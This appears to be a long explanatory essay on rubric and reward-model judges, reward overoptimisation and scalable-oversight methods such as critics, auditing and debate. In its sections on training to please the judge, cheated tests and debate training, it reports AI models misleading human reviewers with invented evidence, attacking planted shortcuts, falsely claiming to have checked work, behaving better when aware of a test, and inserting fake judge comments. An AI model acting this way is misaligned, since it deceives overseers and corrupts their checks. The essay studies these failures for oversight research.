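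Tests for software are harder to write, because nobody has a short rule that defines a correct program for a task described in ordinary language. Qwen2.5 models had F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90 when judging whether programs were correct, but the tests they wrote accepted only 19–42% of the correct programs. Reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 write better tests but didn't close the gap, and it didn't help GPT-5.1.

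In most of the faulty tests, the model had chosen a sensible input but worked out the wrong answer for it. For one model, replacing those answers with the output of a correct program raised the share of usable test suites from 21% to 69%. The repaired tests still caught about 95% of the wrong programs.

A reviewer may not notice that something is missing from a standard. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys, models detected a wrongly included answer six to seven times as often as a missing one. Part of this difference arose because the models also flagged errors in correct keys, but on the word lists a clear difference remained after correcting for these false alarms. A reviewer can see a wrongly included answer on the page but has to think of a missing one, which the model that wrote the key has already failed to do.

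These experiments used word lists and software tests, so they are only indirect evidence about rubrics for letters. But a physician who reviews an AI-written rubric faces the same difficulty. She can strike out a bad criterion, but she has to notice that nothing in the list forbids invented dates. The surgeons similarly left out many of their own decisions.

Chen and colleagues found a check that works much better than asking for another review. They ran each test suite on a program they knew was correct and discarded the suite if it rejected the program. Before this check, the suites wrongly rejected 58–92% of correct programs. The suites that passed rejected at most 5%, or somewhat more when the programs came from other model families. But only 5–39% of the suites passed.

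A hospital could test a rubric in a similar way, on letters that physicians have approved. If a good letter gets a low score, the rubric probably requires something that good letters don't need. To find missing criteria, the hospital would also need to score letters that physicians have rejected and see which ones pass.

### What criteria add to comparisons, and what they lose

A criterion states the reason for a choice, which the choice alone leaves out. If the hospital's system starts writing longer letters, somebody can look up which criterion rewards length and change it. With a reward model trained only on choices, they would have to guess what the model had learned. Criteria can also set a minimum standard, which comparisons alone can't do.

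Judging one criterion at a time also makes each judgement more informative. Suppose a judge gives equal weight to 13 criteria and neither output is clearly better. Motwani and colleagues calculate that one overall choice gives about 1/169 as much information about any single criterion as a choice made on that criterion alone. Making 13 separate choices, one per criterion, takes more work than making one overall choice, but it provides about 13 times as much information about each criterion as 13 overall choices would. This assumes the judge can keep the criteria apart and the list contains the right ones.

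A rubric omits whatever the expert didn't think of or couldn't put into words. Comparisons can capture some of that. "This sentence doesn't read right" is useless as a criterion, but an editor can easily choose between two versions of the sentence, and a reward model can learn from many such choices.

A rubric's mistakes are also more consistent than a tired physician's. If the rubric doesn't mention invented dates, the grader will ignore them in every letter, and more grading will not average out the error. Physicians' comparisons have this weakness only for errors that the physicians themselves consistently miss.

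Developers can combine written criteria with comparisons, as Motwani and colleagues did when they compared stories on one criterion at a time. A hospital could write criteria for dates and doses, which a grader can check against the record, and collect comparisons for tone. It would still have to decide how much kindness makes up for a missing warning. Physicians could help by choosing between letters with different strengths, and the hospital could use the Bradley–Terry model to turn their choices into weights. No amount of kindness should make up for a wrong dose, so the hospital would do better to reject a letter with that error than to deduct points for it.

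## What happens when an AI system is trained to please its judge?

A hospital's scores will contain some errors no matter how it combines criteria and comparisons. These errors may do little harm on ordinary letters, since the judge overrates some and underrates others. But training favours the letters that score highest, and a letter can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it.

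### Selection favours the judge's mistakes too

Suppose an AI system writes nine drafts of a letter. Whatever a draft's quality, the judge may score it correctly, two points too high or two points too low. The hospital keeps the three drafts with the highest scores:

| Draft | True quality | Judge's error | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 | no |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | no |
| 3 | 4 | +2 | 6 | no |
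| 4 | 6 | −2 | 4 | no |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 | no |
| 6 | 6 | +2 | 8 | yes |
| 7 | 8 | −2 | 6 | no |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | yes |
| 9 | 8 | +2 | 10 | yes |
| Average of all nine | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 | |
| Average of the three kept | 7.3 | +1.3 | 8.7 | |

The judge's errors cancel out across all nine drafts, but they raise the average score of the three that the hospital keeps. Those three average 2.7 points more than the full set, and only half of that difference reflects better quality.

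If all errors were like this, harder selection would still improve quality somewhat, as in the formula for best-of-N selection with a noisy judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives a similar result under the same kind of assumptions. The expected gain in quality is a fixed share of the gain in score, equal to the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error.

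Quality can fall if the judge also makes rare but large errors. Suppose one draft in 1,000 has a quality of only 2, but something about it makes the judge give it 11. The rest are like the nine in the table. If the hospital always picks the draft with the highest score, these are the average results:

| Drafts to choose from | Score of the chosen draft | True quality of the chosen draft |
|---|---|---|
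| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 16 | 9.7 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.6 | 4.2 |
| 5,000 | 11.0 | 2.0 |

A test on ordinary letters would probably miss this flaw in the judge, because it affects so few of them. But when the judge has 5,000 drafts to choose from, the flaw determines almost every choice. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect, because it makes whatever scores well more common. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

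A judge can overrate a system's work even when the system isn't trying to fool it. When Reddy M and Karmakar prompted a language model to write programs that a judge would overrate, the judge's scores did not rise. But selecting the programs the judge scored highest from a set of honestly written ones produced large overratings.

Selection also changes which errors are left. Suppose 100 drafts include 20 with a wrong dose and 20 with an invented date, and a physician catches 90% of the wrong doses but only 10% of the invented dates. She catches 20 of the 40 errors, and the drafts she approves still contain two wrong doses and 18 invented dates. A second physician with the same habits would catch only about 18% of the remaining errors. Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to have this effect on AI-written research, leaving mostly errors that reviewers tend to miss.

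### Measuring the rise and fall

To measure overoptimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of many outputs, and collecting enough human judgements would be expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its *gold* score as the true quality. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 pairs of answers labelled by the 6-billion-parameter model. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning.

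The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the system's outputs have moved from what it originally wrote. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed these formulas:

best-of-N selection: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

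Here α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly the judge's errors pull it back down. For best-of-N selection, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula based on results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

They think β mostly reflects answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in that data but stop being better beyond a certain length. Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Optimising a larger language model didn't make the problem worse. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost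 the same distance.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits systems trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much additional data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, they found that the highest gain in gold score grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This growth is so slow that going from 10,000 comparisons to 300,000 helps only about as much as going from 600 to 10,000. The pattern held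 even when random noise reversed a third of the choices, although a plain logarithm fitted some of the results about as well.

A gold model is right by definition, so these experiments leave out the errors that human judges make. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it. A reward model that predicted those judges' choices perfectly would still have rewarded the hand for seeming to grasp the ball.

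### Do people accept more wrong answers?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human reviewers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Reviewers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and reviewers had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests.

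For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on chatbot users' general preferences. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated reviewers, who mostly wrote a few simple tests.

| Training | Change in how often reviewers approved an output | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
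|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model's true accuracy barely improved. The reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. After training, the model supported its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the reviewers wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy rose and the model misled people far less often.

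In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from them. The reward models never received the passages at all. So the model usually couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could only reward answers that sounded right. With the general reward model, accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after, which is what guessing would achieve.

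Chandna and colleagues repeated the training in that setting with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave the full passages to both it and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, Llama 3.1's accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

They didn't repeat the human part of the study, and they retrained the model in only one of the three settings. The programming task was less affected, with about a third of its problem descriptions cut short. Wen, the 2024 paper's first author, told them that the reward models saw only part of the story to imitate human judges in earlier work, who hadn't seen all of it either. However, those judges had other help, and the 2024 paper didn't mention the restriction.

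People did accept more wrong answers after this training. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what can happen when a judge can't check the facts and a system can't easily learn them, but much weaker evidence about training where both have the information they need. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

### Cheated tests and false reports

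Coding models also have automatic judges, such as tests that a program must pass. A model can sometimes pass a test without doing the task, or report unfinished work as done. Developers measure this and publish the results in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, OpenAI gave both models extremely hard security problems and planted a shortcut outside the system they were supposed to attack. Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately. In coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work, for example by falsely claiming to have checked it, four times as often as Astra.

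Anthropic's models have improved on similar tests, according to two secondary accounts of its system cards, *Reward Hacking* and a 2026 article by the agency Digital Applied:

| Behaviour tested | Earlier model | Later model | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted shortcut | GPT-5.6 Sol: 55.4% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% | OpenAI |
| Trying to get round a warning or barrier | GPT-5.6 Sol: 64% | GPT-6 Astra: 19% | OpenAI |
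| Cheating on impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 37.5% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Writing a dishonest summary of a failed coding session | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Claude Fable 5: 4.6% | Digital Applied |

Progress hasn't been steady. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. All these tests were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in everyday use should be much lower. They also don't show how much of the cheating comes from training that rewarded models for passing tests.

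A falling rate may mean that a model cheats less, or only that it cheats less when it recognises a test. OpenAI built the test with warnings after Astra's training had finished, and says it created no training tasks to target the planted shortcuts, so practice on the same tests can't easily explain the improvement. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which makes any remaining misbehaviour harder to detect.

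Some evidence suggests that one recent model behaves better when it is told about a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a planted shortcut in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The results come from a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

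In some other attempts that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's account of its work was so plausible that peralice at first blamed the grader. A closer look showed that the account didn't match the code. Someone who read only the account would have counted these attempts as honest.

### Ways to limit the damage

One remedy is to keep collecting human judgements during training, as Christiano and colleagues did to correct the endless rallies in Pong. If a poor letter starts to score 11, a physician who sees it can mark it down, and the reward model can learn from her judgement. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of training into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, should add βd ln k to the gain, so going from one round to four would help as much as going from four to 16. They didn't test this prediction, which assumes that α and β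 stay the same in every round.

Fresh judgements help only if they are right. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a model to write programs that were scored by a fixed reward model. The scores rose, but the programs' true reward, measured by running them, fell by 90%. When they kept updating the reward model with the results of running a tenth of the programs, the true reward ended up six times as high. Updating it with the same number of judgements from a language model worked less well.

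Averaging several judges' scores reduces the errors they don't share. In the example with nine drafts, quality and error vary equally, so half the gain in score is real. Averaging four judges with independent errors would raise that share to 80%, by Gao and colleagues' formula. If half of each judge's error variance were common to all of them, four judges would reach only 62%, and no number of judges could exceed 67%. Reward models trained on the same physicians' choices probably share many errors. Aouad and colleagues cite a study by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title sums up the result: "reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

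Developers can also limit how far training goes. In the example with rare bad drafts, the hospital gets better letters by choosing from 16 drafts than from 1,000. Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original system's outputs, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments this worked no better than stopping early. Aouad and colleagues argue that the limit should depend on the amount of data. For best-of-N selection, their theory implies that ten times as many comparisons let developers choose from roughly ten times as many outputs.

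A limit of this kind doesn't improve the judge, and it gives up any improvement that further training against a better judge would have brought. To find the right stopping point, developers also need a measure of true quality that doesn't come from the judge they are training against, because that judge's score keeps rising.

Later outcomes, such as whether a program works when somebody runs it, can provide such a measure. But outcomes can be slow or ambiguous, and some harms can't be undone by the time anyone sees them. A hospital can avoid the wait by checking letters against the patients' records. It should check a random sample of the letters the trained system now writes, because a judge's success on older letters doesn't show how well it will judge letters from a system trained to win its approval.

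## Can AI assistance help people judge work beyond their own ability?

A hospital can check a date against a patient's record, but much other work can't be checked this way, and even a specialist may not see what is wrong with it. Researchers working on scalable oversight try to help people judge such work by giving them AI assistance. For example, a physician reading a letter about a rare disease might have one AI system that lists possible errors, or two that argue about whether the letter is safe to send. She still makes the decision, but she may be able to judge letters that she couldn't have judged alone.

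### Testing the help on people who know less

To test whether such help works, researchers need questions that are too hard for the judge but whose answers somebody knows. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a method that became known as *sandwiching*, because the AI system's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts judge or answer with the system's help, and experts who know the answers score the results. At the hospital, medical students could judge letters with an AI assistant's help, and specialists would take no part until they marked the students' verdicts.

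Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tested an early form of this assistance in 2022, using exam questions and questions about long passages that people had little time to read. People who could chat with an unreliable language model did better than either they or the model did alone. The comparison with the model matters because people could match its performance by copying its answers.

Sandwiching requires experts who know the answer, so it can't directly test whether a method helps people judge work that nobody understands. It can only show that the method closes the gap between students and specialists. Developers then have to hope that it would also close the gap between specialists and a more capable AI system.

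### Training assistants in stages

In the 2018 paper that set out the two assumptions behind reward modelling, Leike and colleagues also proposed a way to build assistants, called *recursive reward modelling*. To train their hypothetical AI novelist, for example, developers would first train other systems on smaller jobs that people can judge, such as summarising the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop. With these reports, a reader can judge a novel much faster, and those judgements then train the novelist. Once trained, a system can help people judge the next, harder task.

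For this to work, judging with help has to stay easier than producing at every stage, and errors mustn't build up. If each stage independently corrupted 5% of judgements, only 77% would still be sound after five stages. Splitting up the work can also hide how the parts fit together. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their opinions of single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

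### AI-written criticism

A simpler form of help is an AI system that criticises the work. OpenAI studied this in 2022 with summaries and in 2024 with AI-written code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the criticism helped people find flaws in both, but that the critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist. In the 2024 study, people working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones.

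Developers can make a critic report flaws more readily, so that it finds more real ones but also reports more imaginary ones. Suppose a program has ten bugs. A cautious critic reports four of them and one imaginary bug, while a bolder critic reports seven and 14 imaginary ones. If each report takes five minutes to check, the first list takes 25 minutes and the second takes an hour and 45 minutes. Finding three more real bugs is probably worth the extra 80 minutes if the program controls a ventilator, but not if it sorts holiday photographs. A tired reviewer may also start to mistake some of the imaginary bugs for real ones.

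The 2022 study also found that larger models wrote work that was harder to criticise but were better at criticising work. Whether criticism keeps helping as AI improves depends on which effect is stronger.

### Specialists auditing an AI system's evidence

*Deep research* systems search the web and write long reports with references. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in such reports. Each specialist proposed six research questions in a field where they had published, received six AI-written reports, and chose the three they felt most confident about. They then checked 40 claims per report.

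A quarter of the claims were hidden tests. The researchers made most of these by taking a real sentence from a report and adding an error, such as reversed cause and effect or a finding attributed to the wrong source. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. Working alone, they judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

Next came three rounds of auditing, each with a stronger AI system. Where the system disagreed with the current verdict, it put forward its own verdict with evidence, and the specialist decided which case was better. Accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The published breakdown of what happened when specialists met an AI verdict matches the first of these rounds, and its percentages convert into these numbers of claims:

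| Specialist alone | AI system | Specialist after the audit | Test claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 64 |
| wrong | right | right | 32 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 8 |
| right | wrong | right | 19 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 4 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 16 |

The AI system was right about 104 of the 143 claims (73%). With its help, the specialists were more accurate than either they or the system had been alone, because they accepted 32 of the 40 corrections they needed and rejected 19 of the 23 wrong suggestions. But they didn't fix any of the 16 claims that both they and the system had got wrong. Results improved further in later rounds because stronger systems found evidence that the earlier ones had missed.

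Of the 143 test claims, 120 were unsupported. If the scoring only distinguished supported claims from unsupported ones, somebody who answered "unsupported" every time would have scored 84%. That is not a fair baseline for the specialists' 60.8%, because they didn't know the proportions and only 27% of the ordinary claims were unsupported. Their score mainly shows that they accepted too many unsupported claims. They made 56 mistakes, and at most 23 of these can have been about supported claims, so they must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 unsupported ones.

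The final 90.9% is only seven points better than always answering "unsupported". Specialists who just became more suspicious would also have improved on this test, though on ordinary reports they would have rejected many good claims. The table is some evidence that the specialists did more than that, since they usually told the system's good suggestions from its bad ones. But the test had only 23 supported claims, too few to measure well how often specialists wrongly reject good ones. The test reports came from 15 choices, and each specialist made three, so apparently only about five specialists took part. Huang and colleagues also don't report a comparison group that rechecked the claims without AI help, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look.

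A weaker AI system auditing a stronger one did about as well as a stronger one auditing a weaker one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the available evidence limits auditing more than the auditor's skill does.

### Two systems argue before a judge

A single assistant may be wrong or may mislead the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using a second one to expose it. The game works like this:

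1. Two AI systems see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A person reads the debate and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

After training, users can take an answer from step 2 without running a debate. The debates are meant to reward honest answers during training. This depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

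Suppose Alice, one of the systems, says that a letter is safe to send. Bob replies that the patient's record contains no date for removing the cast. Alice points to a note from the fracture clinic that gives the date, and Bob answers that the note belongs to another patient. Each reply has narrowed the dispute, so the physician now has to compare two names rather than read the whole record. If Alice defends the letter's tone instead of answering Bob about the date, she loses because his objection stands.

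In the first experiment, the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest system and a lying system took turns choosing the pixels, and the lying system had to name a false digit in advance, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. However, neither system could misreport a pixel, whereas debaters in an ordinary argument can misreport the evidence.

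### How far could debate extend a judge's reach?

Irving and colleagues also prove a theorem about an idealised version of debate. A judge who can check certificates quickly can handle the problems in NP. If an opponent can reply to the certificate, and the two debaters then take turns for a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

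Counting primes shows how a short debate can replace a long calculation. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to split her count, and says that four are below 8 and three are from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the three, so Alice says that one is from 8 to 11 and two are from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the two, so she says that one is 12 or 13 and the other is 14 or 15. Bob disputes that either 14 or 15 is prime. Alice now has to name the prime and picks 15, and the judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5.

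True parts can't add up to a false total, so each time a false total is split, at least one of the parts must be false. For numbers below 2^50, or about 10^15, the judge would have to follow 50 splits and test one number.

Debate can also deal with claims that something doesn't exist, such as a flaw in a piece of work. If Alice says that no rota for the clinic's 50 physicians works, Bob can refute her by naming one that does. His failure to name one proves her right only if he was certain to find a working rota if one existed, and an ordinary debater might miss it.

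The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and always play as well as possible, so Bob can't miss it. The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake in the final check. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and say that experiments are needed to show whether people are good enough judges.

In the original version of debate, the honest debater needed unlimited computing power and might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which a polynomial number is enough, even against a dishonest debater who can use exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out a complete argument that a person could check, which gives up much of the advantage of narrowing the dispute.

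### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob knew which half of Alice's count was wrong. In an *obfuscated argument*, by contrast, both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can find it. Such arguments appeared in debate experiments before theorists had an answer to them.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on factoring. Suppose somebody multiplies two huge primes and asks two debaters, Alice and Bob, whether the product is prime. Both can use a fast test to learn that it isn't, but neither can find its factors. Alice says it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The rules require Bob to pick one range to dispute. He knows that Alice is lying about at least one range but not which, so he will probably pick one where her claim is true and lose the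 debate.

Their proposed answer changes the debaters' roles. Alice, the *prover*, still breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the *estimator*, now gives a probability for each claim instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach something a person can judge. Alice earns a reward only if she was right about the direction of Bob's error, and a larger error earns her more.

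Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and nobody can tell which. Bob says that each claim is 90% likely to be true, but that they aren't all true. Whichever claim Alice chooses will probably be true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again in the next round, the error falls to about 0.01, so she can't gain much by hiding a flaw that she can't find herself.

However, this also lets Bob defeat some good arguments by expressing a little doubt about each of many claims. To rule this out, the theorem requires an honest prover's argument to be *stable*. This means that if each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a small number.

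Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove that majority, so ρ = 4. A chain of 20 steps that must all be right has ρ = 20, because it could be certain to fail even if each step had only a one in 20 chance of being the faulty one. The protocol therefore suits conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence. A programmer, for example, would have to offer enough tests that no single test mattered much.

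If an honest prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects a true answer, which is a safer mistake than accepting a false one. Other limits are more worrying. The guarantee against a dishonest prover holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't rule out a rare disaster. It also assumes the final human judgement is correct. In theory Bob needs only moderately more computing than Alice, but the amount he needs grows exponentially with the number of claims in each split, so the splits must be small. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

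### People and AI models as judges of debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on claims about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. They balanced the groups so that about half the people in each began with a false belief about the subject. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, a single copy argued for one statement, which was false half the time, and the judge could ask it questions.

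The AI judges in the table had no beliefs planted in their instructions:

| Judge and format | Right before | Right after | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes (p = 0.028) |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | no |
| Groups of people voting after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | yes (p = 0.028) |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | yes (p = 0.044) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | no (p = 0.068) |
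| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes, for the worse |

Debate clearly moved people towards the truth, but it didn't make them good judges. The percentages imply that the debate condition had 92 people, and 92 people tossing coins would score at least as far from 50% as 57.6% about one time in six. Chance could also explain the small difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy, although the debate group had started from a lower score.

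Voting helped more, but discussing the debate in groups left people's accuracy almost unchanged (63.0% before and 62.2% after). Confident judgements after a debate were also right more often. Across the debate and discussion groups, 74% of judgements made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were correct, compared with 61% of all judgements.

The paper's title overstates the results for AI judges. Some improved, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro when the researchers instructed them to hold particular beliefs, but others got worse. Many already knew the facts, so a debate could add little. The smaller open models had more to learn, but none improved significantly.

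Debaters can also win by style. In an experiment with 369 judges, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. The overall effect was significant, but no single technique had a significant effect of its own.

### Debate as a source of rewards

If a debate makes verdicts more accurate, developers can use those verdicts to train AI systems. Elasky and colleagues tested how accurate such verdicts are on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution, and another copy could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, it also judged solutions that only the proposer had defended.

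This is how much the critic raised the judge's score, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions:

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in points | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | yes |
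| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 | no |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | no |

Where the critic helped, the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected hardly any more correct ones. Approving fewer wrong solutions is the more useful improvement for training, because approving a wrong answer rewards the system for its mistake. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so asking for criticism once worked as well as a full debate and took less computation.

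Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. This pattern is plausible, but five pairs of models are too few to establish it as a rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

A judge that is accurate at first may become less accurate once a system trains against its verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), using mathematics problems whose answers they knew but kept out of the training. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions. The solver was rewarded for the judge's approval, and a critic received whatever reward the solver did not. The same model played both solver and critic, so the two improved together.

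Without a critic, the solver learned to trick the judge by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge or the critic. Late in training, nearly all its solutions contained such comments, and the judge's approval rose while the solver's accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak. Kenton and colleagues estimated a 99.9% probability that the critic raised the peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed a little under half of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

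The two-point gain matters less than the stability, since developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The critic also learned to cheat. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting objections to 50 to 150 words stopped this, but may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. The critic learned to quibble over the wording of problems even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often bluffed and invented quotations. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, so a second round of argument may be useful in training even though it added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

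### Agreement as a substitute for argument

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative to debates in which each side must defend its position and can't admit that it was wrong. Two AI advisers who disagree look for the *crux*, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. In each round, each adviser keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and they stop when they agree or after five rounds. A weaker AI model then reads the discussion and answers the question.

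The researchers compared disagreement resolution with debate on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions where the advisers disagreed and exactly one was right. They used two pairs of advisers, two judges and three sets of questions, giving 12 comparisons. The judges averaged 62.1% after disagreement resolution and 49.2% after debate. Disagreement resolution did better in ten comparisons, significantly so in eight. Debate did better in the other two, but not significantly. Debate also did worse on average than showing the judge a separate argument from each adviser (57.0%).

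The result is weak evidence about whether the judge can supervise the advisers. The advisers reached agreement on 607 questions, and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, adopted their answer on 605 of them. Always believing the stronger adviser would have scored 64.6%, slightly better than the whole procedure. So the method helps two competent, honest advisers pool what they know. If they agree on a wrong answer, whether by mistake or on purpose, the judge will almost certainly approve it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and assume that the advisers are generally reliable.

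### When people lean on the help too much

A judge who follows the advice without checking it isn't supervising. Elasky and colleagues saw judges move towards doing this when they had a critic. When gpt-oss-20B judged correctly, it had checked the solution for itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It summarised the critic's opinion as if it were a witness's testimony.

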